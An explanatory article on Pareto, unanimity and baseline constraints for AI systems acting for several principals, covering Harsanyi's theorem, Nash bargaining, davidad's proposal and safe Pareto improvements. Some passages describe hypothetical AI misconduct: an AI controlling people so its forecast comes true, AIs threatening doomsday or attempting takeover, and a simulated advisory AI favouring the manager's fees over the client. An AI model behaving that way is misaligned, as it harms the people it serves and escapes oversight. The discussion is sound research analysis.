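# Pareto and unanimity constraints for AI systems serving several principals

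## Weighted sums, Pareto constraints and unanimity

Pareto and unanimity constraints limit what an AI system may do when it acts for several people, firms or states that want different things. A Pareto constraint allows only actions that leave none of them worse off, and a unanimity rule allows only actions that all of them accept. The usual alternative is a weighted sum, in which designers give each party's interests a fixed weight and the system does whatever yields the largest total, even if that leaves someone worse off.

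*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes two cases. In one, a couple buys a household robot and gives it conflicting commands. In the other, two states, which may be allies or adversaries, consider whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI system together. The stakes are very different, but the formal problem is the same, and the couple's case is easier to think about.

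### Improvement, optimality and consent

The couple, Alice and Bob, are the robot's *principals*. A principal is a person or body on whose behalf an AI acts. Alice and Bob have to agree on a *policy*, a rule specifying what the robot should do after every possible history of observations and actions over its working life, including histories that may never occur.

Each principal has a *utility* function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the principal likes better. Because a policy's outcome is uncertain, the principals judge the policy by its *expected utility*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. The numbers come from choices under risk, which *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates with fruit. Suppose someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, and we score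 them 1 and 0. If this person is indifferent between a strawberry and a 70% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), the strawberry scores 0.7. The endpoints are arbitrary, since using other fruits would stretch or shift the scale without changing the person's preferences, and Bob's choices don't determine the size of his unit relative to Alice's.

The *baseline* is the outcome used to judge whether someone is worse off. Choosing it is hard in general, but here it is life without the robot, which Alice and Bob each value at 4. Suppose three policies are available. Under P, the robot works all day in Alice's noisy workshop. Under Q, it mostly helps Alice and does some cooking for Bob. Under R, it mostly helps Bob.

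| | Alice | Bob | Equal-weight sum | Pareto-optimal | Nobody below the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 4 | 8 | no | yes |
| P | 13 | 1 | 14 | yes | no |
| Q | 8 | 5 | 13 | yes | yes |
| R | 5 | 7 | 12 | yes | yes |

A *Pareto improvement* is a change from the baseline that leaves no principal worse off and at least one better off. Q and R are Pareto improvements, but P is not. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy available to the AI would make one principal better off without making another worse off. P is Pareto-optimal despite Bob's score of 1, because any move away from it would make Alice worse off. A policy worth 5 to each of them would be a Pareto improvement but not Pareto-optimal, since Q gives Alice three more without making Bob worse off.

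A *unanimity rule* allows only what every principal accepts, so each has a veto. But what principals consent to may not be what benefits them. Suppose Alice and Bob vote on a single proposal, both vote by expected utility, and a refusal leaves them without the robot. The rule then passes exactly the policies that leave neither worse off, assuming that someone indifferent votes yes. Outside those conditions, Bob may refuse Q, which would raise his utility from 4 to 5, in the hope of getting R, or he may accept P because he has misunderstood it.

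Voting theorists use a similar name for a much weaker condition. One of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, as listed in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), is that the group should prefer A to B whenever every member does. This condition does not apply when members disagree, so it gives nobody a veto, and any weighted sum with positive weights meets it.

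### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for the weighted sum comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Harsanyi, an economist, was thinking of an observer who ranks policies on behalf of society. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, put an artificial agent with several principals in the observer's place, and the assumptions carry over directly:

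1. Each principal ranks all lotteries over outcomes by expected utility.
2. The AI also ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some function W.
3. Whenever every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the AI. This condition is *Pareto indifference*.

It follows that W is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, plus a constant:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

The theorem is stated for lotteries, whose probabilities are the same for everybody, so it also assumes that the principals and the AI share the same beliefs. It fails where beliefs differ, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain at length in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*.

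The conditions so far allow negative weights. Pitis deliberately kept to the weak condition because, if everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, one might want the AI to go against the sociopath. Stronger conditions, which Pivato sets out in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, fix the signs. If the AI must rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every principal does, no weight can be negative. If it must also follow one principal's strict preference whenever nobody opposes it, every weight can be positive. The weights are unique up to a common rescaling if, for each principal, there is a pair of lotteries between which only that principal has a preference.

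Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an argument, using almost no algebra, for adding the principals' utilities rather than multiplying them or taking their minimum. Suppose Alice would like an apple and Bob a strawberry, each gets a coconut otherwise, and the AI assigns zero to the outcome with two coconuts. In one coin toss, both get their fruit on heads and neither does on tails. In another, only Alice gets hers on heads and only Bob gets his on tails. Each person has the same even chance of getting their fruit in both tosses, so both are indifferent between the tosses and the AI must be too. Since the AI ranks lotteries by expected value, half the value of "both" equals half the value of "Alice only" plus half the value of "Bob only", so the value of "both" is the sum of the other two. When only Alice's fruit is at stake, the AI's ranking must match hers, so its values are her utilities times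 a constant, which is her weight. The argument assumes that Alice's outcomes can be combined freely with Bob's. Longer proofs don't need this assumption, but their weights may not be unique.

How much the theorem excludes depends on how diverse the principals' preferences are. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) observes that if their preferences over a menu are diverse enough, any expected-utility ranking of that menu is some linear combination of theirs. Pareto indifference then excludes nothing, and the only substantive question is how to set the weights, which the theorem does not answer. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights, and that doing so would first require giving a meaning to the scale of each person's utility. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) finds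 that small violations of the Pareto condition still lead to something close to a weighted sum.

The weights also apply to whole policies, not to each day's decisions separately. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that adds up an impatient interest in play and a patient interest in work. The two interests could equally belong to two principals. A day of play is worth 0.5 today, and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value per day. Playing forever then totals 1.00, working forever 3.00, and one day of play followed by work forever 3.20. So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But if it recomputes the same sum each day, it will play every day and end up following the plan worth 1.00, the lowest of the three. The agent avoids this if its policy is fixed once and it remembers that it has already had its day of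 play.

### Why every Pareto-optimal policy has weights

Harsanyi's second assumption is strong, but a designer can't avoid weights by dropping the requirement that the robot rank everything by expected utility and asking only that it end up with a Pareto-optimal policy. *A fungibility theorem*, an essay that credits the result to Stuart Armstrong, shows that once the robot may choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum with weights of zero or more.

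The proof is geometric. In *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, Diffractor recommends learning it because it lets one work out from an outcome how much weight each party received. Each policy is a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. If the AI tosses a biased coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow from then on, each principal's expected utility is the average of its values under the two policies, weighted by their probabilities. The new policy therefore lies on the straight line between the two points. Together, all such mixtures fill a convex shape, and the Pareto-optimal policies lie along its upper-right edge.

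Because the shape has no dents, you can always lay a ruler against that edge at the chosen policy so that the whole shape lies on one side. The ruler's tilt gives the weights, and all points along the ruler have the same weighted sum. No available policy lies beyond the ruler, so none has a larger weighted sum than the chosen one.

With Alice and Bob the edge runs from R through Q to P. Give Alice weight w and Bob weight 1 − w. The totals are:

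- R: 7 − 2w
- Q: 5 + 3w
- P: 1 + 12w

R has the highest weighted sum when w is below 0.4, P when w is above 4/9 (about 0.44), and Q in between. An AI that gives the two utilities equal weight therefore picks P, which leaves Bob at 1. Q's range is narrow because Q is only slightly better than a lottery over R and P. A 5/8 chance of R and a 3/8 chance of P gives Alice 8 and Bob 4.75, while Q gives them 8 and 5. If Q gave Bob only 4.5, no weights would select it, but it would not be Pareto-optimal either, because the lottery would be better for Bob and no worse for Alice.

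The converse, that maximizing a weighted sum yields a Pareto-optimal policy, depends on the definition of Pareto optimality when a weight is zero. Suppose Alice has all the weight and another policy is worth 13 to her and 0 to Bob. It ties with P because Bob's score doesn't count, so the AI may choose it even though P is better for Bob and no worse for Alice. Such a policy is only *weakly* Pareto-optimal: no alternative is better for everyone, but one is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Desai and colleagues use this weak definition, so their equivalence holds with nonnegative weights. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, state the same equivalence under the stronger definition above. The equivalence then requires positive weights or a tie-break in favor of the principal with zero weight.

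A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* objected that a procedure that always picks a Pareto-optimal option need not maximize one fixed weighted sum, because different menus of options may call for different weights. Bargaining rules behave this way, including the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the option with the largest product of gains over the baseline. Others replied that a single set of weights is enough if one assigns probabilities to the menus the agent will face and requires Pareto optimality over the whole future. The commenter was not persuaded, because different probabilities would give different weights, and questioned the use of calculating weights after a bargaining rule has already found the answer.

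Both sides seem partly right. The theorem is no reason to build an AI that computes a weighted sum. But a policy, in the sense used here, covers every menu the AI might face, so a Pareto-optimal policy has a set of weights even if nobody wrote them down. A designer who requires only Pareto optimality leaves those weights to chance.

### What the baseline adds

A no-one-worse-off rule is thus distinguished by its baseline. Taken alone, P fails the rule, while Q and R pass, as do many lotteries, including some that contain P. A lottery with a one-quarter chance of P and a three-quarter chance of Q gives Alice 9.25 and Bob exactly 4 in expectation. Bob is then no worse off *ex ante* (before the draw) than without the robot, but he has a one-in-four chance of ending up at 1, which leaves him worse off *ex post* (after the draw). If he wants protection against that, the rule must also exclude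 lotteries that contain P.

The rule leaves open which improvement to choose. Suppose the AI picks the largest equal-weight sum among the policies and lotteries that pass ex ante. It then chooses the lottery just described, which has a total of 13.25, compared with 13 for Q. Alice gets the whole gain, and Bob is no better off than he would be without a robot. The lottery lies on the edge between Q and P, where all points have the same weighted sum if Alice's weight is 4/9 and Bob's is 5/9. The AI is therefore still maximizing a weighted sum, but the constraint has in effect raised Bob's weight from 1/2 to 5/9, just enough to keep him at the baseline.

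Harsanyi's theorem does not apply to an AI of this kind because the AI violates his second assumption. It ranks the lottery above Q and above P, which it is not allowed to choose. An agent that ranks options by expected value cannot do this, because the value of a lottery lies between the values of its parts.

Unanimity breaks the assumption in another way. If the AI ranks one policy above another only when all principals agree, it cannot rank Q against R, because Alice prefers Q and Bob prefers R. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends the theorem to incomplete rankings like this one, and derives a set of weightings instead of a single weighting. Ranking by unanimous agreement is the extreme case, in which one policy ranks above another only if it does so under every nonnegative weighting. This rule commits the AI to no particular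 weights, but when the robot has to act on Monday morning, the rule doesn't determine whether it should choose Q or R.

### Constraint or sum

The main attraction of a constraint is that it can be applied without comparing utilities between people. One needs to know only whether each principal gains or loses. Doubling every number on Bob's scale changes none of his preferences, but P now totals 15, Q 18 and R 19, so the equal-weight AI switches from P to R. Bob's verdict on P stays the same, since 2 is below 8 just as 1 was below 4.

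This matters to anyone who thinks interpersonal comparisons of utility are meaningless. Arrow thought so, influenced by economists such as Lionel Robbins, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* records, though most social choice theorists no longer hold that view. Harsanyi (2008) replied with an everyday example in the dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert will ask which friend would enjoy it most. The answer may be wrong, but a question that can be answered wrongly is not meaningless. A sum also requires comparing only people's gains and losses, not their overall happiness. Harsanyi conceded that errors are likely when the other person's cultural and social background is very different from one's own. His reply is therefore fairly convincing for a couple sharing a robot, but less so for two states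 sharing a powerful AI.

A promise that nobody will lose can also help secure consent, and it is about the simplest thing one can offer a reluctant partner. Bob has a reason not to buy a robot that will follow P. A state that expects to fall below its baseline has the same reason to stay out of a joint project, and it may be able to build its own system. Conitzer and colleagues expect a principled way of combining people's input to win broader acceptance for AI systems, and warn that ad hoc methods may marginalize groups and create a basis for conflict. They are arguing for social choice methods in general, not for vetoes, so this supports the worry about consent more than the remedy.

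The case for a weighted sum starts from what that promise rules out. Suppose a policy gives 999 of a thousand principals ten units each and takes one unit from the last. If those units are roughly comparable across people, the total gain far exceeds the loss, yet the constraint forbids the policy. Sometimes the AI can solve this by compensating the loser out of the winners' gains, or by mixing in another policy that favors the loser, much as the lottery over P and Q makes up for Bob's risk. But this works only if compensation is available and the AI knows whom to compensate and by how much. Otherwise, one person's small loss rules out the policy, however much everyone else would gain.

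A sum of utilities can also be sensitive to how well-being is distributed. The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from choices under risk, and they need not be proportional to well-being. Amartya Sen pressed this point against Harsanyi's claim to have vindicated utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that if utility is the square root of well-being, the sum favors an equal split. Two people with five units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while a pair with ten and zero has about 3.2. People's caution about risk thus makes the sum give more weight to gains for the worse off. This makes the trade-offs less severe but guarantees no one a minimum, so the AI would still take Bob below the baseline for a large enough gain to Alice.

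## Worse off than what: the choice of baseline

Bob can object to P because it leaves him at 1 and his baseline is 4. If his baseline were 1, he would have no complaint, and if it were 6, he could object to Q as well. Which options a no-one-worse-off rule excludes therefore depends largely on baselines that the rule doesn't specify.

Written out, the AI's problem is to

maximize F(π) subject to Eᵢ[Uᵢ(π)] ≥ bᵢ for every principal i

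Here π is a policy, Uᵢ is principal i's utility, bᵢ is that principal's baseline, and Eᵢ is an expectation under that principal's beliefs. F can be any objective, such as the equal-weight sum. Raising a baseline can only shrink the set of policies that pass. If Alice's baseline is 8 and Bob's is 6, no policy passes, because the robot can give Bob at most 5 while keeping Alice at 8.

### Five candidates

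A baseline is the expected utility of some default, so a designer has to specify the default. The choice favors some parties over others.

| Baseline | What each party compares the deal with | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Their position today | People who are well off today |
| No AI | Their future if nobody deploys a powerful AI | People with good prospects anyway |
| Own AI | Their future if each party builds its own | Parties with chips, engineers and money |
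| Random dictator | An equal chance for each principal to decide everything | People whose favorite outcome is terrible for others |
| Boundaries | Being left alone with what is already theirs | People who hold a lot, or who mostly want to be left alone |

The status quo and no-AI baselines differ whenever the world is changing. For a patient who feels fairly well but has a year to live, a policy that gives her five more years in somewhat worse health is a large gain compared with a future without AI, but a loss compared with her health today. The no-AI baseline seems more sensible here, but it requires forecasting a world that nobody will ever observe.

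The own-AI baseline reflects the parties' relative power most closely. It can still leave plenty of room for a deal, since separate projects may end in a race or a war that is bad for everyone. But each party may expect to win that race, and then their baselines can add up to more than any policy can deliver, as with 8 and 6 above.

With more than two parties, the baseline also depends on what happens when only one refuses. If a small state's refusal stops a joint project, its fallback is a world without the AI. If the others go ahead anyway, its fallback is a world with somebody else's AI, which may be much worse. In that case, a designer who uses "no AI" as the baseline gives the state more protection than it could get by refusing.

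A random dictator ignores power. Alice would choose P and Bob would choose R, so an even chance of each is worth 9 to Alice and 4 to Bob. In large groups, the procedure protects individuals poorly. In *On guarantees, vetoes, and random dictators*, Moulin and co-authors define a guarantee as the welfare a person can secure even if everyone else is against them. They prove that when there are at least as many people as outcomes, the only guarantee that cannot be improved is the one from drawing an outcome at random with equal chances. If a million people choose among ten policies, drawing a policy this way gives each person a one-in-ten chance of their favorite, while drawing a dictator guarantees only a one-in-a-million chance.

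### What a stronger fallback buys

The constraint by itself does not choose between Q and R. The Nash bargaining solution does, by maximizing

(Alice's utility − her baseline) × (Bob's utility − his baseline)

With both baselines at 4, Q scores 4 × 1 = 4 and R scores 1 × 3 = 3, but a lottery between them can score higher than either. If the robot follows Q with probability t and R otherwise, Alice expects 5 + 3t and Bob expects 7 − 2t. The product of their gains over the baselines is (1 + 3t)(3 − 2t), which peaks at about 5.04 when t = 7/12. Alice then expects 6.75 and Bob 5.83. Like the constraint, the solution does not require comparing Alice's units with Bob's, since doubling Bob's scale doubles every product and leaves the same option with the highest score.

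Now suppose Alice finds she could build her own robot, worth 6 to her. The product becomes (3t − 1)(3 − 2t), which peaks at t = 11/12. The solution moves to 7.75 for Alice and 5.17 for Bob, so Alice gains one unit from being able to build the robot, even though she never builds it.

| Situation | Baseline (Alice, Bob) | Nash solution (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has an alternative | 4, 4 | 6.75, 5.83 |
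| Alice could build her own robot | 6, 4 | 7.75, 5.17 |
| Both could | 6, 6 | 6.25, 6.17 |
| Alice can damage Bob's fallback | 4, 2 | 8, 5 |

Alice would pay up to one unit for this unused robot, and Bob has a similar reason to get one. If both get one, Alice ends up at 6.25, less than she had at the start, even before subtracting the robots' cost. This closely resembles an arms race, and it could be an actual one if Alice and Bob were states.

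The last row is more worrying. Alice doesn't improve her own alternative at all. She only makes Bob's worse, and she gains 1.25.

### Uncertain fallbacks and protected ones

In practice the person drafting the deal rarely knows the parties' fallbacks. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Critch, who co-wrote the household-robot paper, bases an argument for Pareto optimality on this uncertainty. He treats each party's fallback, which negotiators call its "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", as a random variable. Suppose a plan could be made better for Bob without making it worse for Alice. Bob's alternative might then be better than what the plan gives him but worse than what he could have had, in which case he walks out needlessly. Improving the plan for him removes that risk and gives Alice no new reason to leave. So for any plan there is a Pareto-optimal one with at least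 as good a chance of winning everyone's consent.

A mediator might think, for example, that each fallback is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 10, independently of the other. A plan worth 5 to each person then has a 3/8 chance of satisfying Alice and the same chance of satisfying Bob, so the chance that both accept is about 14%. Q, which is better for Alice and no worse for Bob, raises this to 28%. P is also Pareto-optimal, but it has no chance of being accepted by both because it gives Bob only 1.

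So the argument supports improving any proposed plan, but it doesn't support every Pareto-optimal plan. Under the mediator's assumptions, the chance of acceptance is proportional to the product of the amounts by which the plan exceeds 2 for each party, so the plan most likely to succeed is the Nash solution with both baselines set at 2.

Critch cares about acceptance because he thinks failed deals over AI could lead to fragmentation and even war. He treats fairness as a separate aim that can conflict with cooperation, and he does not offer a formula for balancing them.

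All of this assumes that the fallbacks stay fixed while the parties negotiate. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argues that they often don't. If someone makes a serious threat during a business negotiation, the other side may call the police, and then the person who made the threat can't simply go home. Nash wrote about this problem in 1953, three years after proposing his solution. Utility theory doesn't determine the baseline, because the zero point of each person's utility scale is arbitrary.

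Critch thinks the missing element is protection, because a fallback can serve as a fixed number only if something shields it from the negotiation, as a home does for many people. He calls the general version a *boundary*, meaning whatever separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. To identify a party's fallback, he would first look for a physical barrier strong enough to retreat behind or, failing that, a social convention that protects the party. If there is neither, he would ask whether the parties would have agreed, before knowing which side they would be on, to respect each other's boundaries.

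This deals fairly well with the last row of the table, since damaging the life Bob would have without the robot probably crosses a boundary. It doesn't help with the second row, because Alice can build a robot in her own workshop without touching anything of Bob's.

Boundaries are also least useful when the parties disagree about where the boundaries are. Critch notes that wars are mostly about violating existing borders and drawing new ones, so two states fighting over a province cannot use the border as their baseline. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter, suggested a sequence of boundaries instead, in which the parties escalate when a bargain fails and then bargain again from behind tighter, less comfortable ones. This may describe conflict quite well, but it gives a designer several baselines, and the constraint requires one.

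### Davidad's random dictator

David Dalrymple (davidad), who later directed the Safeguarded AI programme at the British research funder ARIA, made the best-known proposal for bargaining over a powerful AI from an egalitarian baseline. His design keeps a superintelligence in a sealed environment and lets people extract only plans for limited tasks, each with a proof that the plan meets a written specification. The specification has to protect what he calls the natural boundaries of humans, but somebody still has to decide what else goes into it.

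In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), davidad says that the plans should come as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens. He means this both by the citizens' own lights and by an impersonal measure of well-being. He adds a practical reason, which is that engineers and governments need to feel good about the project and work together without hiding their goals. The procedure has two steps:

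1. Every stakeholder submits a model of how the world works and a specification of what a plan must achieve or avoid.
2. The system searches for a Nash bargaining solution, with a random dictator as the baseline.

One attraction of the lottery is that it avoids the arms race in the table. Everyone gets the same chance, so nobody can improve their position by acquiring weapons or chips.

A commenter on the list objected that the baseline gives fanatics enormous power. Some people believe that heretics deserve endless torment, and a powerful AI could inflict it. If such a person might become dictator, everyone else has to offer them concessions to avoid that outcome, however unlikely it is. A one-in-a-billion chance of something a trillion times worse than a bad day is as bad, in expectation, as a thousand bad days.

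The example of Alice and Bob shows a mild form of this. With the random dictator's values of 9 for Alice and 4 for Bob as the baseline, the Nash solution gives Alice 9.13 and Bob 4.10, and the robot follows P with probability 22.5%. Alice's baseline has risen from 4 to 9 because she would choose P if she could, and Bob has to bargain against that higher baseline.

Davidad replied that the commenter had misread the baseline. The dictator may choose only among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence. This rules out torturing heretics, who would be worse off than in that world. In the example, Alice can now choose only Q and Bob only R. An even chance of each is worth 6.5 to Alice and 6 to Bob. This lottery is already Pareto-optimal, so the Nash solution does not change it, and Bob gets 6, up from 4.10.

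The clarified proposal therefore uses two baselines. No one may end up worse off than in the world without superintelligence, and the random dictator baseline affects only how people share the gains. This answers the torture example if some Pareto improvement exists in a population of billions, which the commenter doubted. The proposal also leaves open whether the protection against harm applies before or after any lottery is drawn. If Alice may pick a lottery that keeps Bob at 4 in expectation, she will take one with a one-quarter chance of P, and the final bargain moves to about 7.19 for her and 5.54 for Bob.

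Elsewhere in his list, davidad also uses a world without powerful AI to discourage unnecessary grabs for control. The AI incurs a penalty when events diverge from the path they would have taken if no powerful AI had acted. Davidad points out that this can backfire, because an AI with a detailed forecast of that path has a reason to control people so that the forecast comes true. His remedy is to make the AI deeply uncertain about human behavior, so that leaving people alone is the best way to keep divergence low. Another commenter asked how to define divergence when everything a useful AI does has knock-on effects. That seems like a fair question for anyone who wants to use a no-AI baseline.

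Davidad does not seem to have published a different bargaining baseline since 2023, but the plan around it has changed. Nora Ammann now runs the programme. Her May 2026 thesis for it, *Safeguarded AI*, still calls for "quantitative bargaining solutions" to combine stakeholders' preferences, including when information about those preferences is incomplete, but that passage does not specify a particular solution or baseline. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on verified gatekeepers for powerful AI less likely than before.

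According to *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Davidad no longer assumes that the world will coordinate to make everyone use AI safely. He now expects many aligned AIs to form a coalition against rogue ones. A bargain among all citizens over a single system's plans seems hard to fit into that scenario.

### When each party has its own AI

If every party already has its own AI, the natural baseline is the outcome of ordinary bargaining between those AIs. Nobody knows what that outcome would be. Each party may sincerely expect to do better than the others, and each has a reason to claim that it would even if it doesn't expect to.

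A *safe Pareto improvement* changes how the AIs bargain so that every party does at least as well as it would have done under the original bargaining. This holds however the original bargaining would have gone, so nobody needs to know that. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken, in which each player chooses whether to dare or swerve.

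| Choices | Original payoffs | Replacement payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each replacement payoff is half the original plus 2.5. This only rescales and shifts each player's payoffs, so each has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If they play the replacement as they would have played the original, the switch can't make either worse off, even if each is convinced that the other will swerve.

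The players create the replacement by agreeing in advance what will follow from their choices. They might each write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, reveal the papers together, and then carry out the actions and payments that produce the listed payoffs. If both write "dare", for instance, they draw lots, with a 5/12 chance that they really clash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve.

The extra value comes from a third action available to the second player, conceding outright, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never concede unprompted, since swerving always gives it more. But the total of 8 is higher than the 6 they can otherwise reach, and the first player can transfer some of it to the second.

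Safe improvements do not always exist. If the game can already end with the highest possible total payoff, for example, payments between the players cannot improve that outcome for one without worsening it for the other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on random two-player games, with 50,000 games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting players pay each other, or commit to destroying some of their own payoff, produced safe improvements substantially more often than earlier methods. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use. This creates a new bargaining problem, though none of the options leaves anyone worse off than the original game.

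A change that benefits everyone if everyone adopts it may still be unattractive to adopt. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study this problem for AIs that can inspect each other's commitments, for example by reading source code. Each AI keeps its usual strategy and adds a *renegotiation* clause. If the other AI also has this clause and bargaining fails, each proposes outcomes that are better for both, and they accept one that both proposed.

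The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half the say, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With a clause that rules out the doomsday threat being carried out, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but each then tries to take over without the device. That outcome is terrible, but it is better for both than doomsday.

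Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton report in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that, under certain assumptions, each AI prefers to add a particular kind of clause, whatever strategy it started with. If they all do, each gets at least what it would get from the Pareto-optimal outcome it likes least. In a dispute over how to split something, this is roughly what it would get by surrendering completely. This minimum is low, but it rules out mutual annihilation whenever both sides prefer surrender to annihilation, and the AIs don't have to agree on what is fair.

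The result assumes that the AIs commit independently and that each can verify what the others' commitments would have done in different circumstances. It also assumes that no AI expects the others to bargain harder because it has added the clause. This last assumption may fail, because an AI loses less from a failed negotiation once conflict is less destructive, and so may raise its demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes an AI that demands 60% whether or not its counterpart accepts the arrangement, but would have demanded only 50% had it known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. The arrangement leaves the counterpart no worse off than under the original strategies, but the AI chose its original demand with the arrangement in mind. That choice moved the baseline, as Alice did when she invested in a robot she never meant to use.

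Later work has relaxed the timing assumption, but without a comparable guarantee. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) adds a period before bargaining in which AIs make commitments, choose whether to learn of each other's commitments, and develop new capabilities. An AI could use that period to commit to never accepting less than half. The Center worries that hasty commitments like this could make safe improvements impossible. Even where safe improvements work, the examples the Center favors make a weak party safer from destruction without changing its bargaining power.

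### A floor for the client

Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, apply a baseline constraint to an everyday conflict of interest. A wealth manager uses an AI to recommend investments for a client, and the AI's choices affect both of them. For each case it selects a portfolio and a level of service by maximizing

λ × client's value + (1 − λ) × manager's value

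where λ is the client's weight. Both must do at least as well as under a declared *reference service*. Legal duties and the client's mandate come first, and the AI may not trade them off against anything.

One of their constructed examples shows that changing the reference can change the AI's choice. The first option is worth 1 to the client and 0.5 to the manager, and the second is worth 0.75 to the client and 1 to the manager. The reference service is worth 0.75 to the client and 0.5 to the manager, so neither option leaves anyone worse off. With equal weights, the AI picks the second option, which scores 0.875 against 0.75. If the firm instead declares the first option to be the reference, the client's floor rises to 1 and the AI has to choose the first option, even though the weights are the same.

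The manager also has a floor, which may leave the client worse off. In another example, only two services are available. One is worth 1 to the client and 0.25 to the manager, and the other is worth 0.75 to the client and 0.5 to the manager. A manager's floor of 0.5 excludes the first service, which is better for the client. Kurz and colleagues want the firm to record how much the client loses because of the floors and how much because of the weights. This seems wise, since a reviewer who looks only at the weights would miss the loss from the floors.

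The paper also reports a simulation with four invented client mandates, each in two versions. The reference service was to hold cash for a fee of 0.4%. This baseline was so low that every option meeting the other requirements was at least as good for both parties, so the floors excluded none of them. In six of the eight cases, the AI chose a more expensive level of service than was best for the client. The client gave up between €1,178 and €2,264, and the manager gained between €3,062 and €10,381.

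The AI made these choices using forecasts from December 2021. Kurz and colleagues then recalculated the results with the exchange rates and bond yields of 2022, keeping their invented scenarios for growth assets. On average, clients ended up €77,967 below the reference service and managers €8,816 above it. The client's floor therefore held ex ante but not ex post. The manager's income came from fees that did not depend on the market.

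## Whether any policy could satisfy everyone

A set of floors is useful only if some policy meets all of them. Thomas Cederborg was the commenter who doubted that davidad's constraint would leave anything to bargain over. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg (2025) argues that when the principals are a very large group of humans, anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, will make things worse for somebody. In that case no policy is a Pareto improvement, so the rule forbids every policy.

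### The threat that the constraint removes

The argument grew out of a flaw in an older proposal, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, introduced in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). As he later summarized it in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves better, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things.

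People might still disagree after all that reflection, so a later version adds a parliament in which each person's delegate bargains and votes on what the AI will do. The delegates must act as if a random draw will settle the vote, although it won't. If a majority were certain to win, 51% of people could do whatever they liked to the other 49%. The prospect of a draw gives the majority a reason to compromise, but it also makes a random dictator the baseline for the bargain.

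Yudkowsky's own numbers show the trouble with that. Suppose 1% of people would like to create a hell for everyone else. Score heaven as 1, nothing at all as 0, and hell as −100. Before any bargaining, an ordinary person expects

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is below zero, so ordinary people gain slightly by handing the entire future to the 1%. If the 1% wanted something only ten times as bad as heaven is good, an ordinary person would expect 0.89 and would concede much less. People therefore get more from the bargain the more harm they want to do. Bluffing would not help them, because the delegates know what everyone really prefers.

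Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, describes a nastier version in which the fanatics want punishment rather than resources. Ideally, the AI would hurt all heretics as much as possible, in the fanatics' view, but they would trade a small chance of that for a large chance of a lesser punishment. The heretics' delegates agree to the lesser punishment because a small chance of the maximum seems worse. The lesser punishment can be arbitrarily bad, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky credits Cederborg with the point and calls it "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start from a random dictator.

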